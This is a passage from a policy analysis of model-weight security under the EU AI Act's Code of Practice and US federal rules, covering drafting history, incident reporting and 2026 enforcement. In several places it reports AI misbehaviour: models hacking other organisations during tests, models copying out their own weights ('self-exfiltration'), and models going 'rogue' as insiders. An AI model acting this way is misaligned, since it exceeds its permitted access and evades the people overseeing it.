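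But the Code does not specify how capable the state attackers that a company must withstand are. A signatory could include states in its security goal but plan only for their broad, untargeted operations, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard. The Code's definition of insiders partly fills this gap, because it would cover a foreign agent who takes a job at the company.

The minimum omits intelligence services, which is some evidence against the Chinese-theft argument. The evidence is limited, because the minimum is also close to what developers could realistically achieve in 2025.

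### The required defences

Appendix 4 of the chapter sets out the defences in five parts.

| Subject | What the developer must achieve | Examples of the listed methods |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders and malicious software off the company's network | Multifactor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Weights in storage, transit and use | Track every copy and prevent unauthorized copying | A register of all copies, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption |
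| Interfaces | Stop weights leaking through software that can read them | Security reviews of the software, access checks at least every six months, limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Reduce the risk of theft or sabotage by staff and models | Background checks, isolated environments for models, checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Confirm that the defences work | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for reporting flaws, intrusion detection |

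Each item in the appendix pairs an objective with a method. A company may use a different method if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company may also phase in the defences as a model becomes more capable.

This duty is much firmer than California's. A signatory that stored its weights unencrypted, with no equivalent protection, would break the Code whatever its own plan contained.

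Some of the Code's security requirements are weaker than they look. A company needs regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only as appropriate for the risk, so a large developer with a good security team might never have one. The Code also requires "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to protect the weights while the model is running, but only "as appropriate". A company could reasonably cite cost or technical limits as a reason not to use it, and an inspector would have no fixed standard to hold the company to.

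The Code also makes weights slightly harder to guard, because signatories must usually give independent evaluators access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A thief could get in through an evaluator, as the intruders at Anthropic reportedly did through a contractor. Samwald and colleagues dealt with this by requiring evaluators to have their own security procedures, and by letting companies provide access through an online interface or the company's own hardware instead of handing over the weights. Contractors who might be able to read the weights must also pass background checks.

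### The exemption for models that open-weight models have overtaken

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption takes into account how much a thief would gain over someone who used an open-weight model, a question that supporters of the American bills did not raise.

The exemption fits the misuse argument well, but it is also consistent with the Chinese-theft argument, because a model that is less capable than a free alternative gives its owner little technological lead to protect.

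The exemption will be harder to apply than to justify, because the Code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. Since the Code's measures are to be interpreted in light of systemic risk, a company should not claim the exemption if its model is better than the best open one at anything dangerous. A model that equals the best open one is not exempt, because the exemption covers only inferior models.

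The exemption also covers more models as open-weight developers catch up. In a July 2026 paper on AI and cybersecurity, the Council of the EU said the gap between open models and the frontier was narrowing, and it expected criminals to gain access to frontier abilities over time. Developers' newest models will probably stay ahead of open ones for now. An older model could lose its protection under Commitment 6 while its developer still sells access to it, although the Act's own cybersecurity duty contains no such exemption.

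### What the AI Office learns, and when

A signatory must give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it puts a model on the market, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days. The report includes the Security Goal, all the defences in place and an explanation of how they meet the goal. The explanation should cover how far the defences follow relevant standards or guidance, and the Code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example.

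The public sees only a summary, from which the company can remove anything that would weaken its security. The AI Office gets the full version. Senator Wiener could have adopted the same arrangement in California. However, a company can redact the AI Office's copy where a national security law that binds it requires this, which may matter for American companies. If the US government classified information about how a developer defends itself against foreign spies, the AI Office might not see it.

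The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office depend on the kind of harm:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

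The glossary defines "(self-)exfiltration" as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The five-day deadline covers both a model that copies itself out and a thief who copies it. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

For signatories of the Code, a theft of model weights is better read as a serious incident even if it has hurt nobody, because otherwise the line about exfiltration would add almost nothing to the rest of the table. A developer that wanted to keep such a theft quiet could argue that it is not yet a serious incident, since the Act defines one by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. That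 argument would be stronger for a provider that had not signed the Code, because only the Act would bind it.

The first report must give the dates, the model, the chain of events, any harm, and what the company has done or wants the authorities to do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Recovering a stolen copy would usually be impossible, but a company can count a theft as resolved without doing so. It must assess and reduce the remaining risk, and repair the harm "if possible".

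### The test case under the EU rules

If the American developer in the hypothetical theft has signed the Code, it must tell the AI Office within five days, even though the foreign intelligence service has not used the model against anyone. Under California's law, or New York's from January 2027, the same developer would not have to report the theft. The Code does not require it to tell any American agency, so the Commission might learn of the theft before the US government does.

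Whether the developer broke its security duty depends partly on how the service got in. If it recruited an employee, the theft was an insider attack, which every Security Goal must cover. The AI Office could ask whether the developer had put in place the background checks and access limits in Appendix 4. If the service broke in from outside with tools that no criminal gang has, the developer could reply that its Security Goal did not cover such an attacker. The AI Office would then have to argue that the developer should have expected one, or that its security was not "adequate" under the Act itself.

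It is less clear whether the EU rules cover a model its developer has not released, because the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market. Signatories to the Code of Practice have promised to manage risks during development too, and the Commission interprets that promise broadly. In April 2026, asked about Anthropic's cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU, the Commission's spokesman said the company's commitment to the Code obliged it to assess and reduce risks from services whether or not it offered them there, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. No court has ruled on whether the Commission could fine a company on that basis.

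If it could, the maximum fine would be 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer just over California's $500 million revenue threshold, that is at least fifteen times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the security chapter may not apply to them because few providers have models with systemic risk.

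Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For weight security, xAI has made the same promises as the full signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code, and no major Chinese developer has signed it. Article 55(1)(d) still binds any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. A company that hasn't signed has no agreed list of attackers to defend against or defences to use, so it has more freedom but is less certain what the Commission will accept.

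The Act also requires Chinese providers, like American ones, to protect their models from theft. A law meant mainly to stop Chinese firms from taking American technology would be unlikely to require this of Chinese providers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, test their models and order corrections. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also fine providers directly. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

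Legal commentators disagree about the maximum penalty for ignoring a request for information. Lawfare gives it as 1% of revenue or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives the full 3% or €15 million. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, supports Mondaq because it sets one ceiling for all the breaches it covers. The difference could matter in a theft case, where a company might find it cheaper to withhold evidence than to admit that its security was poor.

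The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The Commission heard about the first cases before its powers took effect. By 31 July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed it on incidents in which their models hacked other organisations during tests, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers cyberattacks as well as stolen weights, so a signatory would have to report a serious attack of this kind.

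In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August.

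One set of questions dealt with training data and copyright. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, including how companies protect their models against what Mondaq calls "physical, human and AI-related risks". The second set is the closest the Commission has come to enforcing Article 55(1)(d). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview reported by Euractiv. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

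Virkkunen first identified the recipients in October, naming OpenAI and Anthropic and adding that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests. In the same interview, reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she made the catastrophic-misuse argument, warning that very capable models might one day help to develop biological weapons or fall into the hands of terrorists. Her warning shows how the official in charge of enforcement saw the danger in 2026, but it is poor evidence of what persuaded the people who adopted the Act two years earlier.

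The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all, a dispute that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. The attacks happened during testing, so the dispute may well stem from the same uncertainty about unreleased models that affects the hypothetical theft.

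On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that every company had by then answered the August requests, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), covering the same briefing, reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If companies can miss attacks by their own models, a five-day deadline that starts when they notice a theft may start long after the theft.

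In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen told journalists that formal investigations were possible. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines under these rules, and none of the incidents it asked about was a theft of weights.

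In November, an open letter to EU leaders called for stronger enforcement. Its signatories included campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The objection also applies to the Security Goal, because the AI Office relies on each company's own account of the attackers it expects and the defences it has built.

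## How the EU's security rules were drafted, and the reasons given for them

The European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in 2024, with a single clause on cybersecurity. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office then drafted the Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Their December draft would have required developers to meet SL3 on RAND's security scale, and their March draft would have added SL4 for any developer that foresaw attacks by a capable state. The final Code requires neither level.

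### The harms and losses in the recitals

An EU law begins with numbered recitals, which state its reasons. Recitals are not legally binding, but courts and officials use them to interpret the binding articles. Recital 110 of the AI Act describes the harms that count as systemic risks, and recital 115 describes the ways a developer might lose control of a model.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) quotes the start of recital 110's list of risks, which includes major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security". The recital also lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, failures of human control, and models that copy themselves. These risks depend partly on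 how secure a model is and whether someone could remove its guardrails.

Under Recital 115, developers should consider accidental leaks, unauthorized releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorized access and theft. The recital links these to systemic risk from malicious use or attacks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Neither recital names a country or distinguishes theft by states from theft by others.

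Legislators listed circumventing safety measures alongside theft, which is a clue to their purpose. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a pathogen gains a dangerous use of the model but doesn't reduce the developer's technological lead, because the developer still has the only copy. Listing the two together makes sense if legislators saw both as ways for a dangerous ability to reach the wrong person.

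Recital 110 is about harm that models cause. Its phrase "economic security" could suggest an argument about espionage, because EU officials use it elsewhere for concerns that include the leakage of technology to rivals. But when a company's model is stolen, the theft itself causes the company's loss, whatever the model later does.

### How the security commitment changed

The experts chaired and vice-chaired four groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the third, on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the first draft, published on 14 November 2024, drew on a public consultation that had attracted 427 submissions. The Commission gave participants two weeks to comment on the draft.

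The first draft, from November 2024, covered safety and security in a single measure. RAND's security level SL3 appeared in the second, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 19 December 2024. The chairs wrote that participants had asked for more concrete measures, so they now specified a level of security they believed appropriate. This implies that the first draft set no level.

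The later versions differed considerably:

| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum security | SL3 | SL3 or equivalent | The developer's own Security Goal, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
| State attackers | Encouragement to reach SL4 or above if the developer expects them | Duty to pursue at least SL4 if the developer reasonably foresees them | Only as "other expected threat actors" |
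| What the developer protects | Unreleased weights and related assets such as algorithmic insights | The same, plus training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Listed methods | Required | Illustrative | Required, unless another method achieves the same objective |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited reviewer | Regular, where necessary to reduce systemic risk | If internal expertise is inadequate |
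| Models inferior to an open-weight model | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

In December the chairs wrote that developers had to stop "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders. They said the aim was to reduce systemic risks from "possession" of the weights. They mentioned states only as attackers that some developers might expect, and did not name any.

The chairs did not say why they chose SL3 rather than SL2 or SL4, only that they anticipated feedback on the choice. Somebody had wanted more detail, which is a reason for having a level but explains little about what the chairs feared.

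The December draft also contained two numerical targets. A company was to apply the specified protections to 100% of the copies of its unreleased weights and to 100% of the interfaces that gave access to them. The chairs had marked these targets as preliminary, and in March they dropped such indicators throughout the Code.

### Looser methods and a firmer duty on states

Participants sent 336 submissions on the December draft. The third draft, European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), followed on 11 March. In the notes to its security section, which European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces in full, the chairs gave reasons for three changes:

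- Participants had found the required measures too prescriptive, so a company could now choose its own tools as long as it reached SL3.
- Participants wanted companies to apply security in proportion to risk, so a company could give priority to its more dangerous models. It could, for example, guard the later versions saved during training more closely than the early ones.
- The chairs added AI models to the list of possible insiders, to cover a model that goes "rogue" while its developer is using it internally.

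The drafters made the last change because they feared losing control of a model. They would have had no reason to make it if they had worried only about foreign spies.

The notes contain no explanation for the large change in the rule on state attackers. In December the chairs had only encouraged companies to aim for SL4 or higher if they expected state-level thieves. In March they wrote that a company "shall advance research on and implement" stronger security, in line with at least SL4, if it reasonably foresaw attackers in RAND's fourth class, which covers the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies.

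Under the December draft, the developer in the hypothetical theft would have kept its commitment if it had properly reached SL3, even though a foreign intelligence service got in. Under the March draft, the AI Office could have asked whether the developer had foreseen such an attack. RAND's public study had described these operations in detail, so a large developer would have struggled to deny it. If it said yes, the AI Office could have asked why its security was below SL4.

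But elsewhere in the March draft, the chairs wrote that SL4 security measures "do not yet exist and are the subject of active research." They were giving an example of how a company might set a limit on risk. In the example, a model would be unacceptably risky if it could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. The company would need SL4 security before reaching that point.

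Under the draft, a company that foresaw state attackers would therefore have taken on a duty it could not fully meet. It would have escaped that duty by claiming to foresee none, so the draft could have given developers a reason to think less about such attackers.

The example also shows most clearly how the chairs connected security with danger. In it, a company needs SL4 because of what the model could do to other people's computers. The requirement does not depend on the model's price, the developer's lead or the nationality of a likely thief. The chairs warned that the example showed only the structure of a risk limit and that they did not endorse its content, but they chose it themselves, and it closely fits the misuse argument.

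### What disappeared in July

Samwald and the other chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety and security chapter removed both RAND levels from the final text but kept RAND's study as an example of guidance that a company might compare itself with.

The final text keeps the substance of SL3 in its description of an external attacker and its list of defences, but it no longer requires companies to meet an outside benchmark that their critics could look up.

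The rules on state attackers changed more. The March draft had set the security level a company should aim for if it foresaw attacks by intelligence services. In July the chairs left it largely to the company to decide which further attackers to defend against and how strongly, subject to the AI Office's view of what was adequate.

The chairs published their drafting principles with all three drafts. One principle was that measures should be specific enough for a company to know how to meet them. The final wording on other expected attackers follows this principle poorly. It better fits another, that the Code should stay useful as technology changes and refer to sources that others keep up to date. RAND's levels date from 2024, so a fixed reference to them would have become outdated.

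Commitment 6 also no longer included algorithmic insights, training data and training code. RAND's later work suggests that a rival may gain more from stolen methods than from stolen weights, so drafters mainly trying to protect a technological lead would have wanted to keep these items. The misuse argument is a weaker reason to keep them, because a thief who has only the methods must still pay to train a model. Recital 115 mentions algorithms and data sets, so the Act would have allowed the chairs to keep them.

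The exemption for models that open-weight models have surpassed first appeared in July. It fits the misuse argument, but it also spares companies the cost of securing older models, so business participants may well have asked for it.

The chairs included notes with each draft explaining what they had changed and why, but the final Commitment 6 has no such note. The removal of both levels, the largest change in the drafting history, is therefore the least explained.

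### What companies and campaigners said

Companies could speak to the chairs directly. After the December draft, the chairs planned a workshop with model providers in the week of 20 January 2025 and one with member states the following week, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The looser March measures came out less than two months later. This timing is consistent with company pressure, but the chairs' notes give only "feedback" as the reason for the change, and many of the roughly 1,000 participants could have provided it.

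HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, commented during the drafting. The company says in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it proposed simulated attacks, channels for disclosing flaws, and rewards for finding them, and that many of its recommendations are in the final text.

That is true in that Appendix 4 includes simulated attacks and rewards. But both were already in the December draft and are ordinary practice in the security industry, so the chairs may have included them without prompting. HackerOne also sells these services. Its account describes a request for rules that would increase demand for its own products, a motive unrelated to who might steal a model.

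The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the social effects of AI, responded to the March draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards. She argued that a few AI models now power thousands of products in the same way. She wanted the Code to reflect the interests of people who use those products or are subject to them.

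Her argument resembles the California Report's point that many applications depend on a model's weights. It supports careful regulation of the few companies that make such models and gives a reason to prevent sabotage. Like the report's point, it has little bearing on copying.

When the Code was published, the Commission explained its focus on the most advanced models by citing the risks of lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and of loss of control, according to *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, who was by then trying to win signatures, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs.

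Her remark suggests that companies had real influence on the Code, but an official inviting companies to sign a voluntary document would naturally flatter them, so it is better evidence of how the Commission promoted the Code than of how the chairs wrote it.

### Did the chairs write down what companies already did?

The first argument for codification is a shared word. In their December 2024 draft, the chairs referred to "unreleased" weights, as companies had in the Seoul commitments seven months earlier, and cited those commitments elsewhere. In March 2025 they defined unreleased weights as any that a developer has not made available for public download. This supports reading the same word in California's law to cover models already on sale.

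There was also some overlap between the people behind California's clause and those behind the EU's. Rishi Bommasani, the California Report's first-named author, was a vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and copyright. He did not lead the work on security, and there is no evidence that he carried the phrase from one text to the other. But both instruments came from a small circle of specialists who read the same studies, so their agreement on weight security is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

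Company policy is a closer parallel to the December draft. Before RAND published its study in May 2024, Anthropic had promised that its ASL-3 standard would harden security against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. The draft divided attackers in the same way, with a firm commitment on the first group and a softer one on the second. The chairs could have taken the division from Anthropic or directly from RAND.

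If Lisa Thiergart's later estimate is right, a commitment to SL3 would have required most companies to do more than they were doing. The December draft therefore codified, at most, the promises of the more ambitious companies.

CSET judged that the final chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices", but its evidence concerned subjects other than security. It pointed out that companies rarely define how much risk they will accept, and that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. A company could be far behind the Code on both and still come close to meeting it on encryption and background checks.

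### The pull of the AI Act

The chairs had to stay within the AI Act. The December draft had required companies to publish their safety frameworks and reports on their models. Although the chairs noted that this was already common practice in the industry, in March they narrowed the commitment so that a company had to publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They gave closer alignment with the Act as the reason.

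On that duty, company practice differed from the statute, and the chairs followed the statute. If they had mainly wanted to codify company practice, they would have kept the duty.

The final security commitment looks like another case of this. In July the chairs replaced "possession of the unreleased weights" with language close to the Act's own. The standard became "adequate" protection, as in Article 55(1)(d), and the three losses to guard against (unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft) all appear in recital 115. The final list of further risks also included "economic security", which was missing from the March list. The chairs probably took the phrase from recital 110.

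This makes it plausible that the RAND levels were dropped because they had no basis in the Act. Lawyers may have doubted that "adequate" could be defined by the measures an American research organisation had placed at SL3, especially as RAND had called those measures informational. But the chairs could have kept SL3 as their interpretation of "adequate", and no published note shows that a lawyer objected.

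The Act also gave the chairs little basis for an argument about rivalry between nations. Its stated aims are a working internal market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A chair who privately worried about China would have had to describe the danger as a systemic risk to the EU. The absence of China from the Code is therefore better evidence of what the chairs could argue within the Act than of what each of them feared.

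In their notes on the security commitments, the chairs did not cite economic espionage or dependence on American companies as reasons, though European governments might have worried about either. Most of the models the rules cover are American, so the rules mainly make American companies guard their own models more carefully. This might protect European customers from sabotage, but it would not reduce their dependence. A government worried about spies in European laboratories would gain more, but only for the few European developers whose models are powerful enough to carry systemic risk.

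Systemic risk is the best supported of the explanations on record. It appears in the Act and in every version of the security commitment from December onwards, and the chairs used it to explain choices such as adding AI models to the list of insiders. Company practice probably influenced which defences they listed. Neither systemic risk nor company practice explains why the chairs abandoned a firm rule on state attackers four months after proposing it.

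### The closed part of the record

The working groups met in closed sessions, and the chairs held separate workshops for providers. In their notes, the chairs did not attribute feedback to particular companies or governments. For the last round, they also planned workshops with civil society groups and with businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Participants had until 30 March to send written comments. The chairs published the final text on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

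Somebody may have persuaded the chairs in those months that SL4 was impossible, that SL3 was too expensive, or that the Act did not allow either. A government may have argued that defence against foreign intelligence services was its own responsibility. Any of these objections could have produced the same final wording. The best places to check would be the written comments on the March draft and the minutes of the provider workshops.

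## US federal rules and orders that named foreign adversaries

Unlike the drafters in California, New York and Brussels, federal officials wrote openly about foreign adversaries obtaining American AI models. The Biden administration dealt with model weights in two executive orders and one export rule between October 2023 and January 2025. By the end of July 2025, President Trump had revoked both orders and the Commerce Department had told its staff not to enforce the rule.

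These rules and orders protected very few weights in practice. They are useful mainly for comparison, because the officials who wrote them were free to make the argument about Chinese theft and had good reason to. Even so, the fear that a rival will obtain a model and the fear of what someone will do with it often appear in the same sentence.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined such a model largely by its dangers, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these dangers.

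Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their training plans, including how they protected training against "sophisticated threats"
- who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected them
- the results of safety tests

Like SB 53 two years later, the order required companies to describe their security measures but did not set a level of security they had to meet. The descriptions went to the government instead of the public, so companies had less reason to be vague, but the order did not require them to follow the measures they described.

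Until Commerce chose other criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold makes more sense as a precaution against engineered pathogens than as a way to protect America's commercial lead, which would have given drafters little reason to single out small biology models.

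The reporting provision named no foreign country. Its stated aim was the "continuous availability" of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The California Report makes a similar point, that many applications depend on a model's weights. A neighbouring provision required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

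Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports with military uses, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled technologies for the first time, under classification number ECCN 4E091.

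The new entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, or to pass them on once they were abroad. The bureau also claimed authority over models trained outside the United States on chips made with American technology, so a European developer could have needed an American licence to export its own weights.

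How the bureau would treat an application depended on where the recipient was and where its parent company had its headquarters:

| Location of the weights | Recipient based in that location | American or allied company operating there |
|---|---|---|
| 18 listed allies and partners | No licence needed if the recipient takes specified security measures | Same |
| Most other countries | Licence needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it | No licence needed if the company takes the measures |
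| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Licence needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it | Same |

The 18 listed places included Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU, but not Poland, Israel or India. A Chinese company could not avoid the rule by receiving weights at a London subsidiary, because the exemption excluded companies with a parent outside the listed places.

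What the bureau left uncontrolled bears on its motives. It exempted published weights, as well as the weights of closed models less capable than the best published model. It placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so customers abroad could still send questions to an American model on American servers. It did not control the methods behind a model. It also let American and allied companies employ foreign nationals to work with controlled weights without a licence, although export law often treats showing technology to a foreign employee as an export.

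The exemption for surpassed models came six months before the one in the EU's Code of Practice and was more precise. It applied to a model that had used fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. An exporter could classify its own model or ask the bureau for guidance, and the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would give technical opinions.

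### Security conditions for weights stored abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, but it wanted the most advanced weights stored outside the United States "only under stringent security conditions". A company using the exemption therefore had to make sure that whoever held the weights had specific measures in place against diversion, which means controlled goods reaching someone the licence did not allow.

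These conditions applied only to copies abroad. The rule required no security for weights kept in the United States, even though the largest collection of frontier weights was there. The bureau reasoned, correctly, that every export adds a place from which someone can steal or divert a model, and that some risk remains even with an approved company in an allied country.

Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but the bureau gave them until 15 January 2026 to meet the three paragraphs of security measures that applied to weights. It stopped enforcing the rule well before then, so no company had to comply with those measures.

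### Two fears in the bureau's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its reasons with the rule, the first being that exporting advanced models "increases the risk of theft or diversion to countries and end users of concern". The countries of concern were Macau and those under an arms embargo. The bureau cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. It considered the risk greater for model weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

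The bureau's text comes closer to the argument about Chinese theft than any text from California, New York or the EU. But its evidence was about smuggled chips, and the bureau cited no theft of model weights.

The bureau also explained that the weights would matter so much to such a country because it could not train its own model without thousands of advanced chips, which American export controls denied it. This is the standard form of the argument from America's lead, and other parts of the rule develop it. The bureau wrote that national security required the United States to "maintain technological leadership". It limited approved data-centre companies in most non-allied countries to clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced training would need. American companies with the widest form of approval had to keep at least half their AI computing power in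 the United States.

The second fear was about use. The bureau relied on an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI could:

- enable advanced military and intelligence applications
- help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction
- support powerful cyberattacks
- assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance

The first and last of these are mainly things a government would do. They don't fit the misuse argument well, because that argument applies no matter who the thief is, and they don't depend on America losing its lead. The other two could come from a state or a small group, and the bureau quoted the Department of Homeland Security making the same point.

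To explain why it would presume against licences for weights, the bureau used the example of a terrorist organisation, which had nothing to do with China. It wrote that the risks "from even one case of diversion are extreme", because such an organisation could gain permanent access to everything the model can do if it obtained the weights. The bureau also said that having the weights makes a model's safeguards easier to remove, a step in the argument that committee staff in California had left unstated.

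The bureau often combined the two fears. It argued, for example, that countries of concern could not use a model for threatening activities unless they had its weights. In this argument, China might steal the weights, but the harm would come from how the model is used.

The details of the weights control mostly reflect a fear that the models would be used to do harm. The bureau justified the 10^26 threshold by predicting that the next generation of models would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. It exempted closed models that a freely available model had surpassed, because anyone seeking to do harm would have "no incentive" to divert them. Leaving access over the internet unrestricted also fits this fear, because the developer's safeguards stay in place when a customer never holds the weights. Officials trying to preserve a US lead would have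 been more likely to control training methods too, and would have thought harder about foreign nationals on developers' staff. The chip caps, by contrast, look designed to keep other countries a generation behind.

Both halves of this reading call for some caution. Export law deals with foreigners by definition, and the statute behind the rule, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the bureau to restrict items that add significantly to another country's military potential while keeping America's technological leadership. An official who worried only about terrorists would still have had to write about rival states and leadership. The commercial cost of restricting internet access could explain that exemption without any theory about safeguards.

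The public record also shows little about how officials reached the decision. The rule came out of a year of discussions with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. The bureau published it as an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January 2025 and invited comments afterwards, so there was no public draft to compare it with. No legislature voted on it. Its declared purposes are clearer than those of any other instrument discussed here, but it is much harder to say which of them persuaded the Defense Department or the White House.

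### A rule that the government stopped enforcing but did not repeal

In May 2025 the bureau told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau promised to publish a formal notice of rescission and later issue a replacement.

More than a year later, the notice had not appeared. According to a July 2026 article in National Law Review, no document in the Federal Register had removed the text, so the control on weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce then committed in its regulatory plan to issue a new rule by the end of September 2026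 that would "formally rescind" the old one.

Commerce could therefore have resumed enforcement with little warning. A developer that sent weights abroad in that period was relying on the government's stated intention not to enforce the rule, which protected it less than a repeal would have.

### Executive Order 14141 and data centres on federal land

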